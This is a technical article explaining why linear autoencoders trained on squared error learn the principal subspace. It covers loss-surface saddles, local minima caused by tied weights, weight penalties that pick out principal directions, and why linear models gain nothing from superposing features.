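# Why linear autoencoders learn principal subspaces and never superpose features

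## Autoencoders, principal components and superposed features

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Copying the input directly would make the task trivial, so many designs include a narrow hidden layer, called the bottleneck. The encoder turns the n input numbers into m numbers at the bottleneck, where m is smaller than n, and the decoder rebuilds the input from them. The method needs no labelled data because each input is its own target. When Baldi and Hornik wrote *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989), the method was still usually called auto-association. They expected a narrow layer to make a network find efficient ways of compressing its inputs, and they pointed to colleagues who had already compressed images this way.

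A linear autoencoder does the job with matrices and constants alone:

h = Wx

x̂ = Vh + b = VWx + b

Here x is the input, W is the encoder (m rows, n columns), h holds the m numbers in the bottleneck, V is the decoder (n rows, m columns), b is a list of constants called the bias, and x̂ is the reconstruction. If the encoder also adds constants, b can absorb them. A linear autoencoder has no nonlinearity such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For any W and V, the reconstructions all lie in one flat slice, of at most m dimensions, through the n-dimensional input space.

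Training adjusts the matrices and the bias to make a loss small. The usual loss is the mean squared error, which is the average over all inputs of

I₁(x₁ − x̂₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of the i-th quantity. When every Iᵢ is 1, the loss is the plain squared error. Because errors are squared, one error of size 2 adds as much to the loss as four errors of size 1. The variance explained, R², measures how well a single quantity is reconstructed. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the quantity's mean squared error to its variance, so it is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a constant guess at the average.

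Much of the work on superposition uses tied weights, meaning that the decoder is the encoder's transpose, V = Wᵀ. The whole map is then WᵀWx + b. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the inner product of the i-th and j-th columns of W, and it shows how much the map mixes inputs i and j.

### Principal components in two dimensions

Suppose two quantities, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Their covariance matrix Σ, the table of variances and pairwise covariances, has 1 in both diagonal positions and 0.6 in the other two. A plot of many samples shows an elliptical cloud whose long axis lies along the line x₁ = x₂.

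The variance of the samples depends on the direction. Along a vector a of length 1, it is aᵀΣa. It is 1 along the x₁ axis. It is largest along the diagonal, a = (1, 1)/√2, where it is 1.6, and smallest across the diagonal, a = (1, −1)/√2, where it is 0.4. These last two directions are the eigenvectors of Σ (vectors that Σ scales without turning), and 1.6 and 0.4 are their eigenvalues. Principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered by the variance along them. The idea comes from the statisticians Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933.

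The eigenvalues add up to 2, the sum of the two original variances. In general, the variances along all the principal components sum to the total variance of the data (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*), so each component accounts for a definite share of that total. In the example, the diagonal accounts for 80 percent.

Suppose now that only one number can pass through the bottleneck. One option is to keep the position along the diagonal and reconstruct both quantities as their average, so the input (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5), the nearest point on the diagonal. The matrix that sends every point to its nearest point in a given subspace, such as a line or plane, is an orthogonal projector. This projection has an average loss of 0.4, which is the variance across the diagonal that it discards. Another option is to keep x₁ exactly and estimate x₂ from it. The best linear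 estimate is 0.6x₁, which gives an average loss of 0.64.

With more than two quantities, the same construction keeps the top m components. These span an m-dimensional space called the principal subspace, which stays the same whatever axes are used to describe it. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate this with nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first two components account for 78.8 and 16.7 percent of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot of the teeth loses less than 5 percent of it.

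Principal components depend on units and are not always unique, and both properties cause problems later. If x₁ is recorded on a scale ten times finer, its variance rises to 100 and the first component moves almost onto the x₁ axis. If the correlation in the example drops to zero with the original units, every direction has variance 1, so any direction could be the first component.

### Features and superposition

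Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, call the quantities that a network represents features. The word has been hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They leaned towards the third but did not commit to it. The choice matters little for an autoencoder, because its features are the n input numbers. One of them might be 1 when a text is in French and 0 when it is not.

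Multiplying out h = Wx shows how the bottleneck holds them:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the i-th column of W. This column is the feature direction of feature i, and the value of the feature sets how far h moves along it. Real networks seem to hold at least some of their features in this form. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent words. In them, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen".

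A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if more than m features each have their own direction, some of those directions will not be perpendicular to each other. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular, while keeping the features recoverable. The simplest readout estimates a feature by taking the inner product of h with that feature's direction. This also picks up a contribution, called interference, from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to that one.

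Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a small example in which three arrows of length 1 point out from the centre of a flat sheet, each at 120 degrees to the other two. Each arrow represents one feature, and the inner product of any two arrows is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, while the true values are 1, 0 and 0. When features are never negative, a ReLU corrects this error completely by setting the two negative readouts to zero. Removing interference while keeping the signal is called filtering, and here it allows two dimensions to represent three features.

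The arrangement works as long as only one feature is active at a time. If two are active with value 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU returns both features at half their strength. If all three are active with value 1, the arrows cancel, h is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. The arrangement therefore relies on sparsity, which means that each feature is zero on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that few words in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King. If each of the three features is active with probability p = 0.05, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7 percent of inputs, compared with half of inputs at p = 0.5.

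Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is one explanation for them, but Shi and colleagues show that rotating two features on perpendicular axes by 45 degrees also produces them. Each neuron then responds to both features, yet the feature directions remain perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. The inner products between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change, distinguish superposition from this harmless case.

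### Where the two claims come from

People often claim both that a linear autoencoder with a bottleneck, trained on squared error, learns the principal subspace and that it never benefits from superposition.

The principal subspace result comes from neural network theory of the late 1980s. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, showed that the best weights for a linear autoencoder can be computed directly from a singular value decomposition of the data matrix, without training. A year later, Baldi and Hornik extended this by proving that the loss has essentially one minimum, at which the network projects its input orthogonally onto the space spanned by the first principal components. Practitioners at the time hoped that their training methods would not get stuck in poor solutions, but they had no theorem to support this,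 and the linear case was one where a theorem could be proved.

The claim that linear autoencoders never superpose features comes from Elhage and colleagues, who wanted to show that neural networks can. They trained two small tied-weight models that differed only in whether a ReLU followed the decoder, and used the linear one as a "well understood baseline which does not exhibit superposition". They argued that when a linear model represents more features than it has dimensions, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit. They also wrote that it was very unclear how far their toy results would generalise to larger networks. Much of the field has since adopted superposition as a working assumption, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still lists it as a hypothesis.

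A linear autoencoder learns the span of principal components, which are perpendicular to one another, but its feature directions need not be perpendicular. The claim about superposition therefore doesn't follow from the perpendicularity of the components. Principal components are vectors in the n-dimensional input space, while feature directions are vectors in the m-dimensional bottleneck. In the example with correlation 0.6 and one hidden dimension, the components are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are perpendicular. The tied encoder that keeps the first of them is the single row W = (0.71, 0.71). Its two columns are the feature directions, and both equal 0.71, so the features share the one hidden dimension completely.

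### Three meanings of "never superposes"

Whether this counts as superposition depends on what the word is meant to exclude, and the literature has at least three answers.

In the geometric sense, a representation has no superposition when no two feature directions overlap. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, use this meaning in their mathematical treatment of the tied-weight model. They call an encoder unsuperposed when WᵀW is diagonal, so that all inner products between different features are zero. Elhage and colleagues instead say that a representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. Taken literally, this test is too broad, because WᵀW is an n × n matrix of rank at most m and is never invertible when m is smaller than n. The test has to exclude features that the network ignores. Even then, it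 does not count overlapping directions as superposition if they are linearly independent.

Under a second meaning, feature directions may overlap, but the overlap never lowers the loss below what the best set of perpendicular directions achieves in the same number of dimensions. This is closest to the argument Elhage and colleagues make. Shi and colleagues measure the benefit of overlap by subtracting one loss from the other.

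Superposition can also be defined by counting the features that can be recovered. By this definition, a linear autoencoder never allows recovery of more than m features, whatever their directions. Counting requires a standard of recovery, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as recovered when its R² is at least 1 − ε, for a set tolerance ε. The paper also makes overlap a condition of superposition, so its definition combines geometry with recovery.

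All three statements are true in the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated, have different variances and equal importance, and the tolerance is strict. If x₁ has variance 2 and x₂ has variance 1, a one-dimensional linear bottleneck keeps only x₁. The two features don't overlap, and overlapping them would bring no benefit.

If both features have variance 1 and are still uncorrelated, keeping x₁ alone gives a loss of 1, and so does keeping the diagonal. A trained network may therefore end up with overlapping directions, although the overlap doesn't reduce the loss, and keeping the diagonal leaves each feature with an R² of only 0.5.

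At a correlation of 0.6, the claim about benefit fails too. The diagonal has a loss of 0.4, compared with 0.64 for storing x₁ alone. Each feature has an R² of 0.8, so both features count as represented in one dimension at a tolerance of ε = 0.2, but neither does at ε = 0.1. Prieto and colleagues conclude from cases like this that principal component analysis "can be viewed as a form of superposition" when features are correlated, which is nearly the opposite of what the linear baseline was meant to illustrate.

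## What a linear bottleneck learns, and what it leaves undetermined

In the example with correlation 0.6, keeping the diagonal reconstructed the inputs better than keeping x₁. The classical theorem extends this comparison to any number of inputs and to every linear encoder and decoder of a given width. Under mild assumptions, it determines the reconstructions completely but places much weaker constraints on the weights that produce them.

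### The best map of limited rank

For any V and W, the best bias b makes the average reconstruction equal the average input. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that training with a bias is therefore equivalent to subtracting the mean from the data and training without one. From here on, x has mean 0 and the model is x̂ = Mx, where M = VW. If the inputs have unequal importances, multiplying each xᵢ by √Iᵢ turns the weighted loss on the original inputs into plain squared error on the rescaled ones. Everything below then applies to the covariance matrix of the rescaled inputs.

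The reconstructions span at most m dimensions, so M has rank at most m. Any n × n matrix of rank at most m also factors into an n × m matrix times an m × n matrix, so the bottleneck constrains only the rank of M. The problem is therefore to find the matrix of rank at most m that minimises the average of |x − Mx|².

Eckart and Young solved a more general version of this problem in 1936. Suppose the columns of a data matrix X are the N samples. The singular value decomposition splits X into a sum of rank-one matrices, each scaled by a positive number called a singular value. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best approximation to X of rank at most m keeps the m terms with the largest singular values, and its total squared error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. Since MX has rank at most m, no linear autoencoder can have a smaller error. The orthogonal projector onto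 the top m principal components achieves this minimum.

For an autoencoder there is also a short direct proof. Let S be the subspace that the columns of V span. All reconstructions lie in S, and the point of S nearest to x is Px, where P is the orthogonal projector onto S. For a given S, then, the best possible map is M = P. (This step never uses the linearity of the encoder, which is why Bourlard and Kamp found no gain from nonlinear hidden units.)

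That leaves the choice of S. By Pythagoras, |x|² = |Px|² + |x − Px|², so the smallest loss goes with the largest retained variance. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the principal components, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. The retained variance is

λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … + λₙcₙ, where cᵢ = |Puᵢ|².

Each cᵢ measures how much of uᵢ lies in S. It is at least 0 and at most 1, and the cᵢ always add up to m, the dimension of S. Choosing S is like spending a budget of m with a limit of 1 per component, so the best choice is to spend it all on the m largest eigenvalues. S is then the principal subspace, and

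M = UUᵀ, with loss λₘ₊₁ + … + λₙ,

where U is the matrix with columns u₁, …, uₘ.

If three inputs have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, their total variance is 7. A two-dimensional bottleneck that keeps u₁ and u₂ retains 6 and has a loss of 1. Keeping u₁ and u₃ gives a loss of 2, and keeping u₂ and u₃ gives a loss of 4. A plane that contains u₁ and the diagonal between u₂ and u₃ has c = (1, ½, ½). It retains 5.5 and has a loss of 1.5, so splitting a dimension between u₂ and u₃ is worse than using it all for u₂.

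Baldi and Hornik pointed out that the trained network's error on a new input, as on a training input, depends only on the input's distance from the learned subspace. If a reconstruction is fed back in, the network returns it unchanged, because it already lies in that subspace.

### The loss surface

A formula for the best weights doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Gradient descent changes V and W in small steps that reduce the loss, and it could in principle stop at a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at all nearby points but higher than at some distant one. This could not happen if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips). *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (Baldi and Lu, 2011) lists as a common misconception the belief that the problem is convex because the map is linear and the error quadratic.

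The rank limit breaks the convexity. The matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) and zeros elsewhere both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2, so a one-dimensional bottleneck can't represent it. The loss is also nonconvex in the weights, even with a single input and a single hidden unit, where it is λ(1 − vw)². Both v = w = 1 and v = w = −1 reconstruct the input perfectly, but the point halfway between them, v = w = 0, has loss λ.

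Holding one of the two matrices fixed makes the loss convex in the other. Suppose Σ is invertible and the fixed matrix has rank m. For a fixed decoder, the best encoder is

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which computes the coordinates of the nearest point in S and doesn't depend on the data at all. For a fixed encoder, the best decoder is

V = ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹,

which is ordinary linear regression of the inputs on the hidden values. Baldi and Lu prove that a procedure that alternates between these two formulas from a random start converges to a point where both hold.

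The gradient is zero wherever both formulas hold, and Baldi and Hornik characterized all of these critical points. The first formula gives VW = P. Multiplying the second by WΣWᵀ and then by Vᵀ gives PΣP = ΣP. The left side is symmetric, so the right side is too, which means that ΣP = PΣ and that Σ maps S into itself. If the eigenvalues are all different, S must then be the span of m eigenvectors. Every critical point of full rank therefore projects onto the span of some m principal components, and its loss is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

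All of these selections except the top one are saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Baldi and Hornik show this by tilting the subspace slightly. In the example, the plane of u₁ and u₃ has loss 2. Turning u₃ towards u₂ by an angle θ makes the variance along the turned direction cos²θ + 2 sin²θ, or 1 + sin²θ, so the loss falls to 2 − sin²θ, however small the turn. Turning u₁ towards u₂ instead raises the loss to 2 + 2 sin²θ. Some turn lowers the loss whenever the network omits a component with a larger eigenvalue than one it keeps. None of these points is a local maximum, because for a fixed decoder the loss always curves upwards in W.

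Critical points can also waste hidden dimensions by keeping fewer than m components. Kunin and colleagues counted the independent downhill directions at every critical point. If the network keeps ℓ components, there is one for each pair of a kept and an omitted component in which the omitted one has the larger eigenvalue, plus (m − ℓ)(n − ℓ) for the unused dimensions. For eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 and two hidden dimensions, this gives:

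| Components kept | Loss | Downhill directions |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ and u₂ | 1 | 0 |
| u₁ and u₃ | 2 | 1 |
| u₁ only | 3 | 2 |
| u₂ and u₃ | 4 | 2 |
| u₂ only | 5 | 3 |
| u₃ only | 6 | 4 |
| none | 7 | 6 |

Baldi remarked in *Linear Learning* that the saddles with the lowest loss are the hardest to escape, because fewer directions lead down from them. The table shows the same pattern. A network that starts exactly at a saddle, such as one with all weights zero, never moves. Random starting weights avoid this, and Kunin and colleagues conclude that gradient descent then reaches the global minimum if its steps are small enough and it runs long enough.

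### What the theorem assumes

Baldi and Hornik assumed that Σ is invertible, which means that the data vary in every direction. When the data have low rank, the loss doesn't constrain what M does to the directions in which they don't vary. Baldi and Lu suggest restricting the problem to the subspace in which the data vary, where the theorem applies again.

The second assumption is that the eigenvalues are distinct. For the best subspace to be unique, only λₘ and λₘ₊₁ need to differ. With eigenvalues 4, 2 and 2 and two hidden dimensions, the best plane must contain u₁, but its second direction can be any direction in the plane of u₂ and u₃, and the loss is always 2. With eigenvalues 4, 4 and 1, the best plane is unique but the individual components within it are not. Baldi and Hornik note that ties don't really change the geometry of the loss surface. But ties matter in superposition experiments,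 which often use uncorrelated features of equal variance. If those features are also equally important, all n eigenvalues are the same, so every m-dimensional subspace is optimal, and which one a network learns depends on its starting weights.

Adding linear layers doesn't change the optimum, because a chain of matrices multiplies out to a single matrix whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer. In Baldi and Lu's example, a network with layers of 10, 5, 3, 5 and 10 units has the same best map as one with layers of 10, 3 and 10. Baldi and Hornik asserted that deeper linear networks have no bad local minima either, but the full proof came much later, in Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016). It covers squared error at any depth and any combination of widths, given full-rank data and distinct eigenvalues. The survey *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*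 (2020) calls that proof rather complicated and cites a later, simpler one.

Depth makes the saddles flatter. With one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction in which the loss curves downwards. Kawaguchi showed that with two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no such direction. The simplest case is a chain of three single weights with loss λ(1 − abc)², which has a saddle where all three weights are zero. If all three are 0.01, the loss is about two millionths of λ below its value at the saddle. In a chain of two weights, both 0.01, the drop is a hundred times larger. Training can therefore spend a long time near one of these flatter saddles.

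*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result that deep linear networks have no bad local minima, known for squared error, to any convex differentiable loss. However, the extension requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input or at least as wide as the output, so it doesn't cover a bottleneck.

### Tied weights can trap training

The third assumption, that V and W can change independently, fails for many of the models used to study superposition, because they tie the decoder to the encoder. Tying leaves the optimum unchanged, since UUᵀ already has the tied form with W = Uᵀ, but the guarantee about local minima no longer holds. Baldi and Lu had warned that constraints on the matrices can create local minima in linear networks, and Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*, found some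 that arise from tying.

Two inputs and one hidden unit are enough to show how. Suppose that in the training data x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ is always 0. The best tied encoder is W = (1, 0), with loss 0. Now start from W = (0, √3). The hidden unit responds only to x₂, so it is always 0, and so is the reconstruction, which gives a loss of 1. A small step to W = (ε, √3) produces the reconstruction (ε²x₁, √3εx₁), and the loss becomes

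(1 − ε²)² + 3ε² = 1 + ε² + ε⁴,

which is higher than before. Changing the second weight has no effect while the first is zero. The starting point is therefore a local minimum, although a perfect solution exists. To store a little of x₁, the unit also has to write some of it into x₂, and the tied decoder makes this error larger than the gain.

A separate decoder removes the trap. If the encoder moves to (ε, √3) and the decoder to (δ, √3), the loss is 1 − 2δε + 3ε² + δ²ε², which is below 1 when ε = δ/3 and δ is small but nonzero.

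The number 3 in this example is the squared length of W, which must be greater than 2 for the trap to exist. Golikov and colleagues prove the general version for an encoder that responds only to directions in which the training data don't vary. If every eigenvalue of WWᵀ is greater than 2, this is a local minimum that isn't global. If any eigenvalue is less than 2, a small change to the weights can lower the loss.

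Gradient descent can end up there if the starting weights are large. A tied hidden unit whose weight vector has squared length a multiplies the signal along its direction by a. The error along that direction is then (1 − a)² times the variance, which for a greater than 2 is worse than reconstructing nothing. Gradient descent then shortens the vector, but also turns it towards directions where the data vary less. If the data have no variance in some directions, the vector may reach them before it is short enough, and training then stops shortening it because it no longer causes any error.

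Golikov and colleagues worked out when this happens for networks with many inputs and comparatively few hidden units. Let κ be n times the variance of each starting weight, which is about the squared length of each row of W at the start. Let w₀ be the fraction of input directions in which the training set has no variance. Training gets trapped when

κ > 2 and κ²w₀²/(κ − 1) > 4.

For Gaussian data with fewer samples than inputs, w₀ is 1 minus the ratio of samples to inputs. Trapping starts at a κ of about 3.5 with one sample for every ten inputs, and at about 15 with one for every two. If the training data vary in every direction, trapping doesn't happen at any κ.

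These conditions are easy to avoid. Starting weights with variance 1/n give κ = 1, and a model that trains on unlimited newly generated inputs has no directions without variance. In simulations on a subset of CIFAR-10 images, networks followed the predicted courses, including getting trapped, although those that started exactly at the threshold drifted away from the prediction late in training. The formula for κ describes the limit of very large networks over a fixed training time, so it doesn't determine where a particular finite network ends up, but the local minima exist in networks of any size.

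### Any invertible matrix fits in the middle

When training does succeed, it determines the product VW but not V and W separately. Take any invertible m × m matrix C, replace the decoder V by VC and the encoder W by C⁻¹W. The product is

VCC⁻¹W = VW,

so every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is the loss. The full set of optimal weights is V = UC and W = C⁻¹Uᵀ, with one solution for each invertible C. With two hidden dimensions, C has four entries that can vary freely, so the minimum is a four-dimensional surface of equally good solutions.

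When C is the identity, each hidden unit carries one principal component, but the plain loss doesn't steer gradient descent toward that solution. Baldi and Hornik expected C to look random. They used this to explain why the hidden units of trained networks in earlier simulations seemed to contribute equally, and why researchers hadn't noticed the connection with principal components. In the example with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, the first two components have variances 4 and 2. If C is a rotation by 45 degrees, each hidden unit carries an equal mixture of the two components and has variance 3.

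C can also change the angles between feature directions. Suppose the three inputs in the example are uncorrelated features with variances 4, 2 and 1, so that the best network keeps x₁ and x₂ and drops x₃. The obvious encoder has hidden values x₁ and x₂, with perpendicular feature directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An equally good encoder has hidden values x₁ + x₂ and x₂, with feature directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. This overlap doesn't increase the reconstruction error, because the decoder can recover x₁ by subtracting the second hidden value from the first.

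An inner product readout of the first feature would give x₁ + x₂, which would look like interference. The trained decoder uses a different weighted sum and recovers both features exactly from the two dimensions. Overlap between two feature directions is therefore not evidence of superposition in a linear autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights.

Tied weights rule out this kind of distortion. If WᵀW is an orthogonal projector of rank m, the rows of W are orthonormal, so C can only be a rotation or reflection. These preserve lengths and angles, so WᵀW is the same for every choice of C. The inner products between feature directions are therefore meaningful in tied models, although the individual hidden units still aren't.

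### How a weight penalty picks out the principal directions

In 2018 Plaut published a theorem, with experiments, that the principal directions could be read off the decoder of a trained linear autoencoder. C should have made this impossible. Kunin and colleagues began from this result, and when they looked at the code, they found that training had included L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large weights. The experiments were right, but the theorem didn't mention the penalty, and Plaut withdrew it after they got in touch.

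With a penalty of strength γ, training minimises

squared error + γ(|V|² + |W|²),

where |V|² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of V. Doubling V and halving W leaves the reconstructions alone, but if each matrix contributed 1 to the sum before, the total rises from 2 to 4.25. Any C that stretches or shears the hidden space away from the balanced solution costs something in this way, while rotations and reflections cost nothing. Kunin and colleagues prove that V = Wᵀ at every critical point of the penalised loss, so the penalty ties the weights without anyone imposing it.

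A rotation can still mix the hidden units. The principal directions become identifiable for a different reason, which is that the penalty shrinks the reconstruction by a different factor along each component. The factor along uᵢ is

1 − γ/λᵢ,

and components with eigenvalues below γ vanish altogether. Without the penalty, the map multiplies every vector in the principal subspace by 1, so no direction in it stands out. With γ = 0.5 in the running example, the factor is 0.875 along u₁ and 0.75 along u₂. A singular value decomposition of the decoder then returns u₁ and u₂, up to sign, whatever the remaining rotation. The price is a slightly worse reconstruction, with a squared error of about 1.19 instead of 1.

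Kunin and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, with nine hidden units and γ = 10 (on a loss summed over all the images). They trained one network with no penalty, one with this penalty on W and V separately, and one with a penalty on the product VW. Only the separate penalty gave a decoder whose singular vectors matched the principal directions. This fits the theory, because a penalty on the product does not restrict C.

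Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, asked whether training could also give each hidden unit its own component. They used a different penalty strength for each unit. Components with larger variance shrink less and need larger weights, so the loss is lowest when those components are on the units with the weakest penalties. They proved that if every penalty is smaller than the smallest retained eigenvalue, the only minima have u₁ on the first unit, u₂ on the second and so on, up to sign.

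The word "eventually" in their title refers to how long this takes. If the two hidden units in the running example have penalties of 0.1 and 0.2, the penalised loss at the optimum is about 1.58. Rotating the hidden space by 90 degrees, so that each unit takes over the other's component, raises the loss by only 0.015, whereas losing the first component would add several units of error. Gradient descent therefore finds the right subspace quickly, then moves slowly towards the right rotation because the loss is nearly flat along the way.

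The usual measure of this problem is the condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the minimum. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so a large ratio means slow progress along the shallowest. Bao and colleagues show that even with the best possible choice of penalties, the condition number is at least

2(m − 1)(λ₁ − λₘ)[(λ₂ − λₘ) + … + (λₘ₋₁ − λₘ)] / (λ₁λₘ).

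This comes to about 580 for ten retained components with eigenvalues 10, 9, …, 1, and about 6,200 for twenty with eigenvalues 20, 19, …, 1.

Their experiments are consistent with this. On synthetic data with 1,000 inputs, networks with many hidden units failed to get reasonably close to the right alignment within 50,000 passes through the data, even with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and often works better in narrow valleys. The problem is barely visible in the reconstruction error, which falls early and then hardly changes while the rotation is still wrong.

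They also tried a version of nested dropout, which trains the network to reconstruct from only its first hidden unit, then its first two, and so on. It has the same optimum and a similar slowdown. Adding a small rotation of the hidden space to each gradient step avoided the slowdown, because the rotation changes the alignment of the axes without affecting the reconstruction. So the slowness comes from relying on a weak penalty to turn the axes. Anyone who only wants the principal components can stop training once the subspace is right and compute them directly from the m hidden values.

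### Principal components need not be features

Even a perfectly aligned network gives principal components, which need not be the features. In the example with correlation 0.6, the features are x₁ and x₂, while the components are proportional to their sum and their difference. If x₁ marks French text and x₂ marks text with accented letters, the first component measures something like "French and accented". It is the best single number for reconstructing both, but it doesn't have to match a property that a person would name or that another part of a network would use.

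One could hope that the features are at least recoverable from the components by some further analysis of the covariance matrix. They aren't, because different sets of features can produce the same Σ. The squared error of a linear autoencoder depends on the data only through Σ:

loss = trace of (I − M)Σ(I − M)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Two data sets with the same covariance matrix therefore have the same loss surface, the same minimum and the same saddles.

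Suppose now that x₁ and x₂ are not themselves the features but measurements, such as the activations of two neurons, and that two independent features s₁ and s₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, produce them:

x₁ = (3s₁ + s₂)/√10

x₂ = (s₁ + 3s₂)/√10

Each measurement has variance (9 + 1)/10 = 1, and their covariance is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. The earlier example, in which the two inputs were correlated features on perpendicular axes, had the same covariance matrix. Here the features are independent, and their directions in the input, (3, 1)/√10 and (1, 3)/√10, are about 53 degrees apart. The principal components are the same in both cases, and because they are perpendicular, they cannot line up with both of these directions.

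A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit learns the same weights in both cases. It keeps the position along the diagonal, which explains 80 percent of the variance of x₁ and x₂. In the first case, x₁ and x₂ are the features themselves. In the second, the hidden value is proportional to s₁ + s₂, and the best linear estimate of either feature from this value explains only half of that feature's variance. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a linear autoencoder has kept the features behind its inputs.

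With two hidden units, the autoencoder reconstructs the data exactly in both cases, and both pairs of features are exact weighted sums of the hidden values. But choosing between the pairs means choosing C, and the reconstruction error is the same for every C. L2 regularisation favours the sum and the difference of x₁ and x₂, but these match neither pair. Telling the two cases apart requires a property of the data beyond variances and covariances, such as how often each candidate feature is exactly zero.

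## Why a linear model gains nothing by sharing dimensions

Suppose n uncorrelated features have to pass through m dimensions. A linear autoencoder can give m of them a dimension each and drop the rest, or it can let more than m features share the dimensions. Sharing never gives a lower loss. The proof needs three premises: the loss depends on the data only through the covariance matrix, the map has rank at most m, and the features are uncorrelated.

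### Sparsity has no effect of its own

The previous section gave the squared error of a linear map M, with the best bias, as

trace of (I − M)Σ(I − M)ᵀ.

The error x − x̂ equals (I − M)x − b, and the best b cancels the average of (I − M)x. Each entry of the remaining error is then a weighted sum of the features, shifted to have mean 0, so its mean square equals its variance, which Σ determines for any given weights. For tied weights, Prieto and colleagues give the best bias as (I − WᵀW) times the average input. If the model reproduces some features exactly and drops the others, each reproduced feature gets a bias of 0, and each dropped feature gets a bias equal to its average, which the model outputs for every input.

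Sparsity can therefore affect the loss only by changing variances and covariances. For example, a feature that is 0 on 99 percent of inputs and otherwise 10 or −10 with equal chance has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as a standard Gaussian feature. Three independent Gaussian features are all active on practically every input, whereas two or more of three independent sparse features are active together on only about 0.03 percent of inputs. Every linear map still has the same mean squared error on both data sets, because a sparse feature interferes with the others a hundred times less often, but its squared effect when it does is a hundred times larger on average.

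*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with data that contain two hidden directions. The variance is higher along the first than elsewhere, but along the second it matches the background noise. The positions along the two directions are uncorrelated but not independent. For instance, the second could follow the square of the first. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit finds only the first direction, because the second is indistinguishable from noise in Σ. With a suitable nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, a single hidden unit can learn both. The linear autoencoder still has the lower reconstruction error on new data, because both networks place their reconstructions on a single line, and projecting onto the first principal component minimizes the error under that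 constraint.

The formula also requires the best bias. Without a bias, the average of xxᵀ replaces Σ, and this matrix mixes the features' means with their variances. For example, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath, then a researcher at DeepMind, exactly solved a small ReLU model with two independent features, one hidden dimension and no bias. When both features were important and dense, the best weights were about (0.71, 0.71), so the two features shared the dimension completely.

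The linear analysis explains why sharing appears to help in this case. The weights and features are all nonnegative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the model is effectively linear. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of x₁² is 1/3 and the average of x₁x₂ is 1/4. The top eigenvector of the matrix of these averages lies along the diagonal. Without a bias, the expected squared error is 1/12 if the model keeps the diagonal and 1/3 if it keeps only x₁. With a bias, it is 1/12 either way. Sharing helped only by letting the model estimate the features' average, which a bias does without using a hidden dimension.

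### Dropping the least valuable features is optimal

Since M has rank at most m, by the Eckart–Young theorem no linear autoencoder can do better than projecting onto the top m principal components. If the features are uncorrelated, Σ is diagonal, so its eigenvectors can be chosen as the feature axes, and its eigenvalues are the feature variances. The best solution then keeps the m features with the largest variance and drops the others, and its loss is the sum of the dropped variances.

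Unequal importances affect only which features the network keeps. After the rescaling by √Iᵢ from the previous section, feature i has variance Iᵢσᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of xᵢ. The network should therefore keep the m features with the largest product of importance and variance. It reproduces those features exactly, so their importances have no further effect.

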